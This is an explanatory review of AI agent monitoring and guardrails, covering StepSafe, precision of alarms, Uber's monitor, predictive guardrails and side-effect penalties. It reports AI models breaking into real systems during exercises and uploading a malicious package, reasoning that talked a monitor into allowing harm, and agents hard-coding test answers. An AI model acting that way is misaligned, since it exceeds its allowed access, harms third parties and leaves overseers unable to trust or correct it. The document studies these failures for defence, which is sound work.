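The timing figures are also somewhat generous. Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold on the same transcripts they used to score the monitors. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's in-window share on split-up requests by about 12 points on average. Language models rather than people decided where each of those windows opened, and when different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message 67.5% of the time. The main tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to evade it.

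### Training a monitor to step in at the right time

Most of these monitors were general-purpose language models with written instructions. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to decide when to intervene. In each harmful training trajectory, they marked the signal, where the risk first becomes visible; the boundary, where the agent breaks the rules; and the last preventable step, after which stopping no longer helps. The intervention window runs from the signal to the last preventable step. At every step the monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the action, and the score for that choice depends on which point the trajectory has reached.

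| Position in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm is still preventable afterwards | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training samples several responses at the same step of the same trajectory and compares each with the average of the others. Suppose that just after the signal, two responses ask, one stops and one continues. Their scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and −1. Each response that asks beats the average of the other three by 0.83, and the one that stops beats it by 0.17, so training reinforces both choices, but asking much more strongly. The one that continues falls short by 1.83 and becomes less likely. A mistake later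 in the run doesn't affect this comparison, whereas a single score for the whole run would also penalise the correct decisions before the mistake.

When the monitor repeatedly flagged the same kind of harmless step, Gu and colleagues also had it write a rule explaining why such steps are acceptable. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of those false alarms and none of the real violations they checked it against.

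They tested the result on 4,033 trajectories from five collections. The table gives the percentage of harmful runs in which the monitor did not intervene by the last step at which the harm could be prevented, and the percentage of harmless runs that it flagged at any point. The two versions of StepSafe have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs flagged |
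|---|---|---|
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| StepGuard (an earlier step-by-step monitor) | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| ShieldAgent (judges whole trajectories) | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (a general content filter) | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (StepSafe-4B before training) | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 17.5 |

ShieldAgent misses very few harmful runs, but only because it flags two-thirds of the harmless ones. StepSafe balances missed harms against false alarms better than the other open monitors. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that Gu and colleagues prompted without special training, does better than both versions of StepSafe on both measures. The special training seems mainly to bring a small model closer to the performance of a much larger one.

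StepSafe-4B first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of harmful runs and one step before it in 29.4%. It intervened even earlier in 19.5% and too late or never in 21.3%. Gu and colleagues treat intervening at the last preventable step as ideal because it interrupts the least work. That holds for a monitor that can block an action before it runs, but if the monitor only sent a message to a reviewer while the agent carried on, an alarm at that step would be too late.

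The tests used recordings, so they don't show whether asking the agent a question would have cleared anything up, or whether a blocked agent would have looked for another route. A language model marked the key steps in the training data, as in the harm-window benchmark.

### Nine true alarms among a thousand

Flagging a fifth of harmless runs may sound tolerable in a benchmark where harmful runs are common. In ordinary use, they are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are true, called the precision, is

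$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%,$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, somebody has to spend 168 hours to find nine harmful runs. A perfect catch rate would add only one more true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless run in 11,000.

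At its benchmark rates, StepSafe-4B would stop about seven harmful runs in time and raise 20,000 false alarms. It would probably raise fewer in everyday work, since safe runs in these benchmarks often resemble the harmful ones. But the false alarm rate would have to be far lower for people to review every alarm.

Precision in real use can be much higher than 0.9%. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that most of them worked on at Uber. It processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A first check that takes little compute passes suspicious sessions to a second model, which can look up company policies, known attacks and the source code of the agent's tools. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly security staff testing Uber's defences, and 49% were false.

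A second check can improve precision a great deal. If it passed 90% of the true alarms in the example and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because two models may well flag the same harmless session. Uber's monitor mostly finds employees and agents exposing passwords and other credentials. Li and colleagues say that such leaks are fairly common and other kinds of attack exceedingly rare, so the 34% is weak evidence of precision on rare harms. They also don't report how many problems the monitor misses in live use.

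In a benchmark of 302 tasks built by Li and colleagues, the same system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. But 260 tasks are too few to show that its false alarm rate is low enough. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them, and a 1% rate produced a thousand false alarms in the example above.

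Uber's analysts soon had more credential alerts than they could review by hand. The monitor's sensor gathered records only once an hour, so a credential had often left the company before an alert appeared, and it was usually too late to intervene by the time anyone looked. Uber responded by adding a much simpler program that scans each prompt for strings resembling credentials and blocks any prompt that contains one before it is sent. Of the 212 strings this program flagged, 206 were real credentials. A fixed check on a single step worked better here because credentials have a recognisable form, but Li and colleagues note that such checks fail when the danger depends on context.

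When there are too many alarms to review, the order of review matters. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes ranking the alarms for human reviewers instead of suppressing any automatically. The monitor's original decisions stay in force, so a mistaken ranking delays a review but does not cancel it.

None of this shows which harmful runs the monitor missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of runs that raised no alarm. In the example, however, the one missed harmful run is among about 98,990 harmless ones, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. The paper therefore recommends including in the sample the kinds of cases where the monitor is most likely to fail, then weighting the results to reflect normal use.

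### When an agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. Monitors can read this reasoning as well as the actions. It can provide very early evidence, as when OpenAI's model wrote openly about evading the scanner. But a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes.

Anthropic found an example while investigating four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left access open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that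 they were real.

Anthropic later ran one of its offline monitors, which read transcripts after the fact, on the record of this incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

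Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In another incident, an internal research model eventually identified its target as real and wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed the incident without those remarks, because the actions alone looked much like a normal exercise. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and treat a flag from either as an alarm, but this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

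An agent's written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors as models change. Anthropic cautions that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Its examination of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. If newer models leave more out, or write in a form that is harder to follow, monitors will lose evidence even when the agent isn't hiding anything. Anthropic says that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance, although its two newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed less of this biased reasoning than Mythos 5.

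Monitors that can block actions did better on some of the same incidents. The one in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Its instructions were not to block intended security exercises, and the research model's run looked like one. Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents, so they have the same advantage that OpenAI's safeguards had in the replay.

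### Alarms that arrive after the merge

A good monitor is of little use if it reads the trajectory too late. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using methods engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used public documents to model a typical AI company whose own staff use coding agents. They then looked for responsibilities that nobody clearly holds, safeguards that act too late, and normal working habits that could weaken the safeguards without anything breaking.

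OpenAI and Anthropic have both described monitoring their internal agents offline, after a session ends, so the monitor's score can arrive after a human reviewer has approved and merged the agent's code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* puts OpenAI's delay at about 30 minutes and reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. A half-hour delay may be harmless for a code change that the company can reverse. But if review waits until a ten-hour run ends, a bad action in the first hour goes unread for more than nine hours. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

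According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But the traffic it doesn't monitor may not be random or harmless. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that METR, in a pilot assessment at Anthropic, found that the company's internal monitoring missed all the work that agents handed to other agents.

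Anthropic's search for incidents had a similar gap. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so harmful runs were far rarer than in the worked example. No human team could have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, and the result depends on Claude recognising what earlier monitors might have missed.

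A monitor that works well at first can become less effective. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that keeps granting exceptions to its permissions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaves its review requirements unchanged while agents submit more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. A monitor calibrated on one model's behaviour can also become outdated as soon as the company switches to another model. And as agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, their blind spots can become part of the standard people use to judge the agents' later work.

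They also worry that human reviewers tend to confirm what an agent says it did because they read its explanation together with its code. Mythos 5's reasoning had much the same effect on Anthropic's monitor. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public descriptions, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occur. Their method for studying gradual decline also assumes that no agent is deliberately evading its safeguards. They recommend that companies regularly report how much activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle.

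Watching agents live would avoid the delay, but the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did so, probably because they gave agents small tasks and could check the final result. On a run lasting many hours, that check may come long after the last chance to prevent harm.

Automated monitoring of everything is expensive too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that a bank recording every reasoning step and tool call of its agents would find it impractically expensive to store and process the records. They add that human reviewers are scarce, citing a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer from burnout. Computing costs look easier to reduce. Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and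 a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies keep detailed records only where the stakes are high. That makes sense for harms that people can anticipate, but it could work badly for slow or indirect ones. A company would probably classify an agent that draws up nurses' rosters as low-risk and keep few records of its work. If the nurses started resigning a year later, investigators might have no trajectory to read.

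## Can the consequences be predicted before an action is allowed?

Suppose an agent tidying a company's cloud account proposes to delete an old access key that the weekly backup still uses. A safeguard that checks only the present action will probably allow this, since forgotten keys are a security risk. The backups then stop, and the company may not notice until a disk fails months later. As with the deleted log files, nobody reading the trajectory at the time would see any harm.

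A predictive guardrail forecasts an action's consequences and can warn against or block the action before it runs. The forecast comes from a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action. A correct forecast can help even when every later sign of harm would appear only after the harm had become irreversible. In tests so far, blocking actions based on forecasts has reduced rule violations in office-style work, but it has required considerable computing. Almost none of these tests include a harm that appears late.

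### How SafePred checks an action

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen, partly with cases like the Python upgrade in mind. Its world model is a general-purpose language model with long written instructions. Before each action, SafePred goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the world model receives a description of the screen, the user's task, the safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's current plan.
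3. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
4. It compares both forecasts with the rules and lists any that the action would break. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score $r$.
5. If at least one candidate has $r \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the risk threshold, the agent chooses among the candidates that pass. If none does, the world model explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its action and its plan.

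The loop repeats up to a maximum number of attempts. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what happens if they all fail.

In one test, an agent running a script with administrator rights was about to enter the made-up password "password". The world model predicted that the password could be exposed in logs or scripts and found a breach of a rule against arbitrary decisions. The agent then stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

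The long-term forecast is a short written judgement. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate the future step by step because errors build up from one predicted screen to the next and an attacker can interfere at any point. The forecast also depends heavily on the rules. If no rule covers backups, the world model may correctly predict that a backup will be missing but not flag it as a problem. Chen and colleagues report that vague rules caused some of SafePred's failures.

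### What the 97.6% measures

Chen and colleagues claim safety performance of over 97.6% for SafePred on two benchmarks. WASP tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in GitHub and Reddit pages. OS-Harm tests agents in desktop programs. Chen and colleagues used 100 OS-Harm tasks, some with planted instructions and others in which the agent may do something unsafe on its own. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and SafePred's world model was Qwen3-Max.

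SafePred was compared with an undefended agent, an agent with a general safety prompt, an agent with the written rules in its prompt, and HarmonyGuard, which checks each output against the rules without predicting consequences. The main measure was compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, as judged by a language model.

To isolate long-term risk, they selected OS-Harm tasks in which an action makes later problems harder to detect, replaces the real objective with a substitute measure, introduces a security weakness that isn't immediately visible, or makes human review harder. Such actions include storing a password in plain text and hard-coding the answers to a software test. They found 44 of these tasks, apparently 22 in two versions each. The last two columns of the table convert the percentages for these tasks into counts.

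| Safeguard | WASP compliance (%) | OS-Harm compliance (%) | Long-term tasks without a violation, of 44 | Long-term tasks completed, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 87.0 | 41 | 10 |
| General safety prompt | 77.4 | 95.0 | 44 | 1 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 89.3 | 92.0 | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 92.9 | 93.0 | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 97.6 | 99.0 | 44 | 11 |

The 97.6% score is from WASP, whose risks Chen and colleagues all class as short-term. The undefended agent already complied in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks, so SafePred could improve compliance in only three. A general safety prompt achieved the same compliance, but the agent then completed almost none of the tasks.

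SafePred's real advantage in the table is that it combines compliance with a reasonable number of completed tasks, but this advantage is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports a 35.0% completion rate on long-term tasks, but that is also the rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of the 44 long-term tasks gives 35.0%. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, and 24 of them were short-term. That leaves 11 long-term tasks (25%), one more than the undefended agent completed.

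The criteria also describe kinds of action that tend to cause trouble later, but nobody waited to see whether the trouble came. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and poorly represent delayed or cumulative harm. Their results therefore show that a world model can recognise familiar bad practices, which is useful, but not that it can predict a specific later failure, such as a particular company's backup failing on Sunday.

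### DreamGuard's faster forecasts

Writing a forecast before every action is slow. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed SafePred at 7 to 19 seconds per check. Their own guardrail, released in August, takes about 25 milliseconds because it produces numbers instead of text. A small neural network keeps a numerical summary of the agent's run so far. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts how the action would change the summary and derives two scores from the prediction. One estimates whether the action itself would do damage, and the other whether the run is likely to cause damage soon.

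Lin and colleagues trained the second score on runs in which they knew which action was the first harmful one. Its target was 1 at the step just before that action, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 at any earlier step. In use, DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps so that weak but persistent signs add up, much as in a CUSUM test. It blocks an action if the first score is very high, pauses the run if the combined evidence passes a lower threshold, and otherwise lets the agent continue. To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of several harmless runs and chose a level that only a small share of those runs exceeded.

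On SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened in 26 of 27 harmful runs (96.3%) and 1 of 27 harmless ones (3.7%). Its training runs came from the same collection. On three other collections, it flagged 74% to 77% of harmful runs and 10% to 29% of harmless ones.

DreamGuard's early interventions on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. Its training target was zero for steps more than three steps before harm, so some of these interventions must have come at steps it was trained to treat as safe. Those interventions still prevented the harm, but they may have been false alarms that did so by luck.

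SafePred did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. On SafetyDrift it flagged 37% of harmful runs and 44% of harmless ones, so its warnings didn't help distinguish the two. A competitor's retest may not show a method at its best, and the agent can't revise its actions in recorded runs. But SafePred also did poorly in a live test. In the 48 harmful cases, the agent avoided harm 20 times with SafePred, 35 with DreamGuard and 9 with no guardrail. In the 52 harmless cases, it completed the task 35 times with SafePred, 47 with DreamGuard and 49 with no guardrail.

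DreamGuard gives no reasons for its scores, so a reviewer has to work out why it paused a run. It also can't suggest a safer action, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. It warns only a few steps ahead, so it can stop an agent that is about to share a confidential file but can't foresee an audit a month later.

### Do forecasts make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues examined why these guardrails succeed or fail. They asked whether agents become safer when forecasts influence their actions more, whether the forecasts are reliable, and whether agents use the forecasts' content.

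The experiments used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, such as publishing a report or filing a compliance form, with rules about which tools and information the agent may use. IS-Bench consists of household tasks with physical hazards. Four models served as agents, and in the main tests each also produced its own forecasts. In one setting the agent had no forecasts, and in another it could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the blocking setting, a gate checked the proposed actions and sent any risky one back for revision, as SafePred does.

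The table gives the results for the digital workflows. Both measures run from 0 to 100. Safety adherence starts from a perfect score and subtracts penalties for violations, so it isn't the share of runs that were safe.

| Agent | Safety: no forecasts | Safety: optional | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecasts | Completion: optional | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
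| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Blocking raised the safety score of every agent tested. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the score rose from 72.51 to 78.29, but task completion fell from 89.81 to 85.15. Blocking also increased the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 to 850,000.

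In tests by Zhao and colleagues, optional forecasts had little benefit. Agents asked for one in only 25% to 47% of digital runs. After asking, they nearly always changed what they did next, but the change was from unsafe to safe at most 20% of the time.

Blocking worked less well in the household tasks. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and changed little for the other two models. Token use roughly tripled.

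Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested an optional forecast in the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Without forecasts, Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate sets of digital runs. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking in the digital workflows is not much larger than that 2-point spread, but the gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen and GLM are probably real.

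### Longer forecasts and missed risks

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular action would break a rule. That action was either the current one or a later one, up to five actions ahead in the digital workflows and two in the household tasks.

Several models caught markedly fewer risky actions beyond the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. In the digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B caught a smaller share of risky actions at every later distance than for the current action, whichever version of the rules it received and whether or not it predicted the steps in between. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict agent environments, declined comparatively little. The decline was not always steady, and some household results recovered at the longest distance.

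This test is harder than predicting what one action will cause, because to judge the fifth action from now, a model must first guess what the agent will do in the meantime. A model could fail at that and still know that deleting a key will break a backup. But five actions may take an agent less than a minute, so success on this test would be little evidence that a model can predict a harm that takes weeks.

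Because most actions are safe, a forecaster can miss most risks and still have high accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A forecaster that never warns is correct 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. Another catches 15 of the risky actions and wrongly flags 10 safe ones, so its accuracy is 95.5%, but it misses 70% of the risks. A third catches 45 risky actions and wrongly flags 60 safe ones. Its accuracy is only 93.5%, but it is by far the best of the three for preventing harm. Recall, the share of risky actions that a forecaster catches, is therefore a more useful measure than accuracy.

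The same problem affects one of SafePred's results. On individual steps from WASP, Chen and colleagues report 90.6% accuracy and false alarms on 4.5% of safe steps, but they don't report recall, the share of unsafe steps caught. These figures would mean that SafePred caught 71% of unsafe steps if a fifth of all steps were unsafe, but only 47% if a tenth were.

A world model with good recall may still warn about the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues therefore also checked whether an action broke the rule the model predicted it would break. Scores on this measure also tended to fall for later actions. Both scores were often low when the model had only general safety guidance or rules drawn from other tasks, so an overseer can't rely on a world model to work out the relevant rules by itself.

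### When the forecasts are wrong on purpose

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts in the blocking setting to test whether their content mattered. Replacing the explanations with unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Damaged, missing or irrelevant explanations also raised safety and lowered completion with GLM, but they lowered both with Gemini.

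They conclude that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted. This holds for corrupted explanations, but the gate still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could keep blocking the right actions. The agent lost only the advice on what to do instead, which would explain why it completed fewer tasks.

Only one alteration reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. Each table cell lists safety adherence first, then task completion.

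| What the gate and the agent received | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed forecasts gave the highest safety scores, presumably because an agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score is therefore not enough to show that a guardrail works, since blocking actions at random might also raise the score.

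In the last row, instead of forecasting the result, the program runs the proposed action in a copy of the current state and checks what happens. This helped Gemini a lot, but for Qwen and GLM it was no safer than an ordinary forecast. Better prediction of the immediate result may not help much when violations come from how several actions combine, or when the agent responds badly to a correct warning.

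In one household run, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

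Forecasts can also give false reassurance. In another run, an agent requested a forecast before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The forecaster found no private data in the report and predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then found that the agent had broken a rule about access to related cases.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

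SafePred needs written rules to decide whether a predicted consequence is bad. An older line of research tries to do without them by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add such a penalty to reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives

$$\text{task reward} - \beta \cdot d(\text{actual state}, \text{baseline state}),$$

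where $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from a baseline and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Their version of $d$ measures how many situations the agent could still have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only with more steps. Irreversible changes therefore cost the most, and breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

The choice of baseline can produce strange behaviour. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simulation, it takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the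 agent.

Researchers avoid both problems by comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. But this one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent moves a vase from a table to a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 when the vase is broken in the actual state but not in the baseline, and 0 otherwise.

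| Time | Actual state | If the agent had skipped its latest action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the move | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the table | 0 |
| One step later | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the belt | 0 |
| Two steps later | Broken | Broken | 0 |

By the time the vase breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent never pays for breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues repair this by simulating inaction. Just after the move, they run two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting with the vase on the belt and the other with it on the table. The vase breaks after two steps in the first and stays intact in the second. The penalty adds up the difference over all future steps, with later steps counting for less:

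$$(1-\gamma)(\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \gamma^2.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of 0.81 when it moves the vase. In general, the penalty for lasting damage that begins $n$ steps after the action is $\gamma^n$. Very late damage therefore has almost no effect on the penalty, just as it has almost no effect on the return, so the designer must choose a discount factor that suits the slowest harm she cares about.

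Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in very small grid worlds and don't claim to have solved the problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several difficulties, including that the simulated futures assume the agent will do nothing to prevent the damage. If the agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and wind coming through would eventually knock over a vase, it receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it.

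Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car whose driving agent stops acting on a motorway will probably crash, so almost anything the agent does looks harmless against a baseline of inaction. *From Refusal to Recovery* similarly argues, in the context of guardrails, that an agent's refusal to act is not always safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a different baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Kosoy meant it for judging performance, but it would also make more sense than inaction for the car.

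A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the one-step baseline but penalises only changes that lower the value of the resulting state. The agent estimates that value by imagining different situations. This again requires some judgement of what is valuable, although much of the original appeal of penalising change was not having to write that down.

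All these comparisons depend on a good model. In a grid world, a program can calculate exactly what will happen if the agent stands still. In most real settings, a world model has to predict both futures. Errors that affect both predictions equally will cancel out, which is an advantage over a single forecast. But Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments a trivial action can make the two futures diverge completely, so the agent receives a heavy penalty for almost anything it does. If the designer reduces the penalty to let the agent work, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm.

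A model can also underestimate the difference between the two futures. For the old access key, it would show the difference only if it included the Sunday backup and the key that backup uses. If someone had recorded that information, the agent could probably have looked it up before proposing to delete the key.

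## Why is it hard to correct a system whose mistakes show up late?

Forecasts will miss some harms, and the overseer will learn of those only from their results. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 applications for small loans a day. One decision in a thousand is harmful because the system approves a loan to someone who clearly can't repay it. The harm becomes visible 90 days later, when the borrower stops paying. Suppose also, for now, that anyone who looks at such a default can tell the system caused it.

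The system makes ten harmful decisions a day. By the time the first one comes to light, on day 90, the number of harms on their way is

$$\text{decisions per day} \times \text{share harmful} \times \text{delay in days} = 10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 90 = 900.$$

Suppose the lender finds the fault and fully repairs it that same day. Old loans will still go bad at ten a day for another 90 days. The table compares this with what happens if the lender does nothing.

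| Day | Harmful decisions so far, perfect repair on day 90 | Harms visible so far | Harmful decisions so far, no repair | Harms visible so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 120 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 150 | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 180 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 210 | 900 | 900 | 2,100 | 1,200 |

Until day 180, the visible harms are the same whether the repair worked perfectly or did nothing. A manager who checks the defaults on day 150 will probably conclude that the repair failed. She can avoid that mistake by sorting the defaults by loan date, but she still can't tell whether the repair worked, because no loan made since the repair is old enough to have defaulted. She has to wait unless she can use some earlier measurement in place of defaults.

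Failed repairs allow many more harmful decisions for the same reason. If the first attempt does nothing, the lender finds out on day 180, after another 900 harmful decisions, and a second failure would add 900 more. If the harms appeared after one day instead of 90, each failed attempt would add about ten.

### Correcting too much

People tend to handle such delays badly. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed a game in which four players, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, run a supply chain for beer. Each week the players ship beer to the next link and order more beer, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1. The players may not communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week until week 5, when they switch to eight for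 the rest of the game.

Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 that had no serious bookkeeping errors, with 44 players in all. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customers' orders rose by only four cases, but the factories' orders climbed from four to an average peak of 32. The players ran out of beer, fell an average of 35 cases behind at the worst point, and a few weeks later had a surplus of about 40. Discarding games probably didn't exaggerate the result, since the games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors.

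To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{beer on order}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average $\beta$ was only 0.34, and just five players had a value above two-thirds. Sterman compares ignoring what is on order to ordering dinner again every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. One factory player with a $\beta$ of zero ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of that beer arrived. The orders peaked at 50 cases, and the stock later reached 69. Another factory player, whose distributor's orders varied even more, took everything on order into account and so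 smoothed out the swings.

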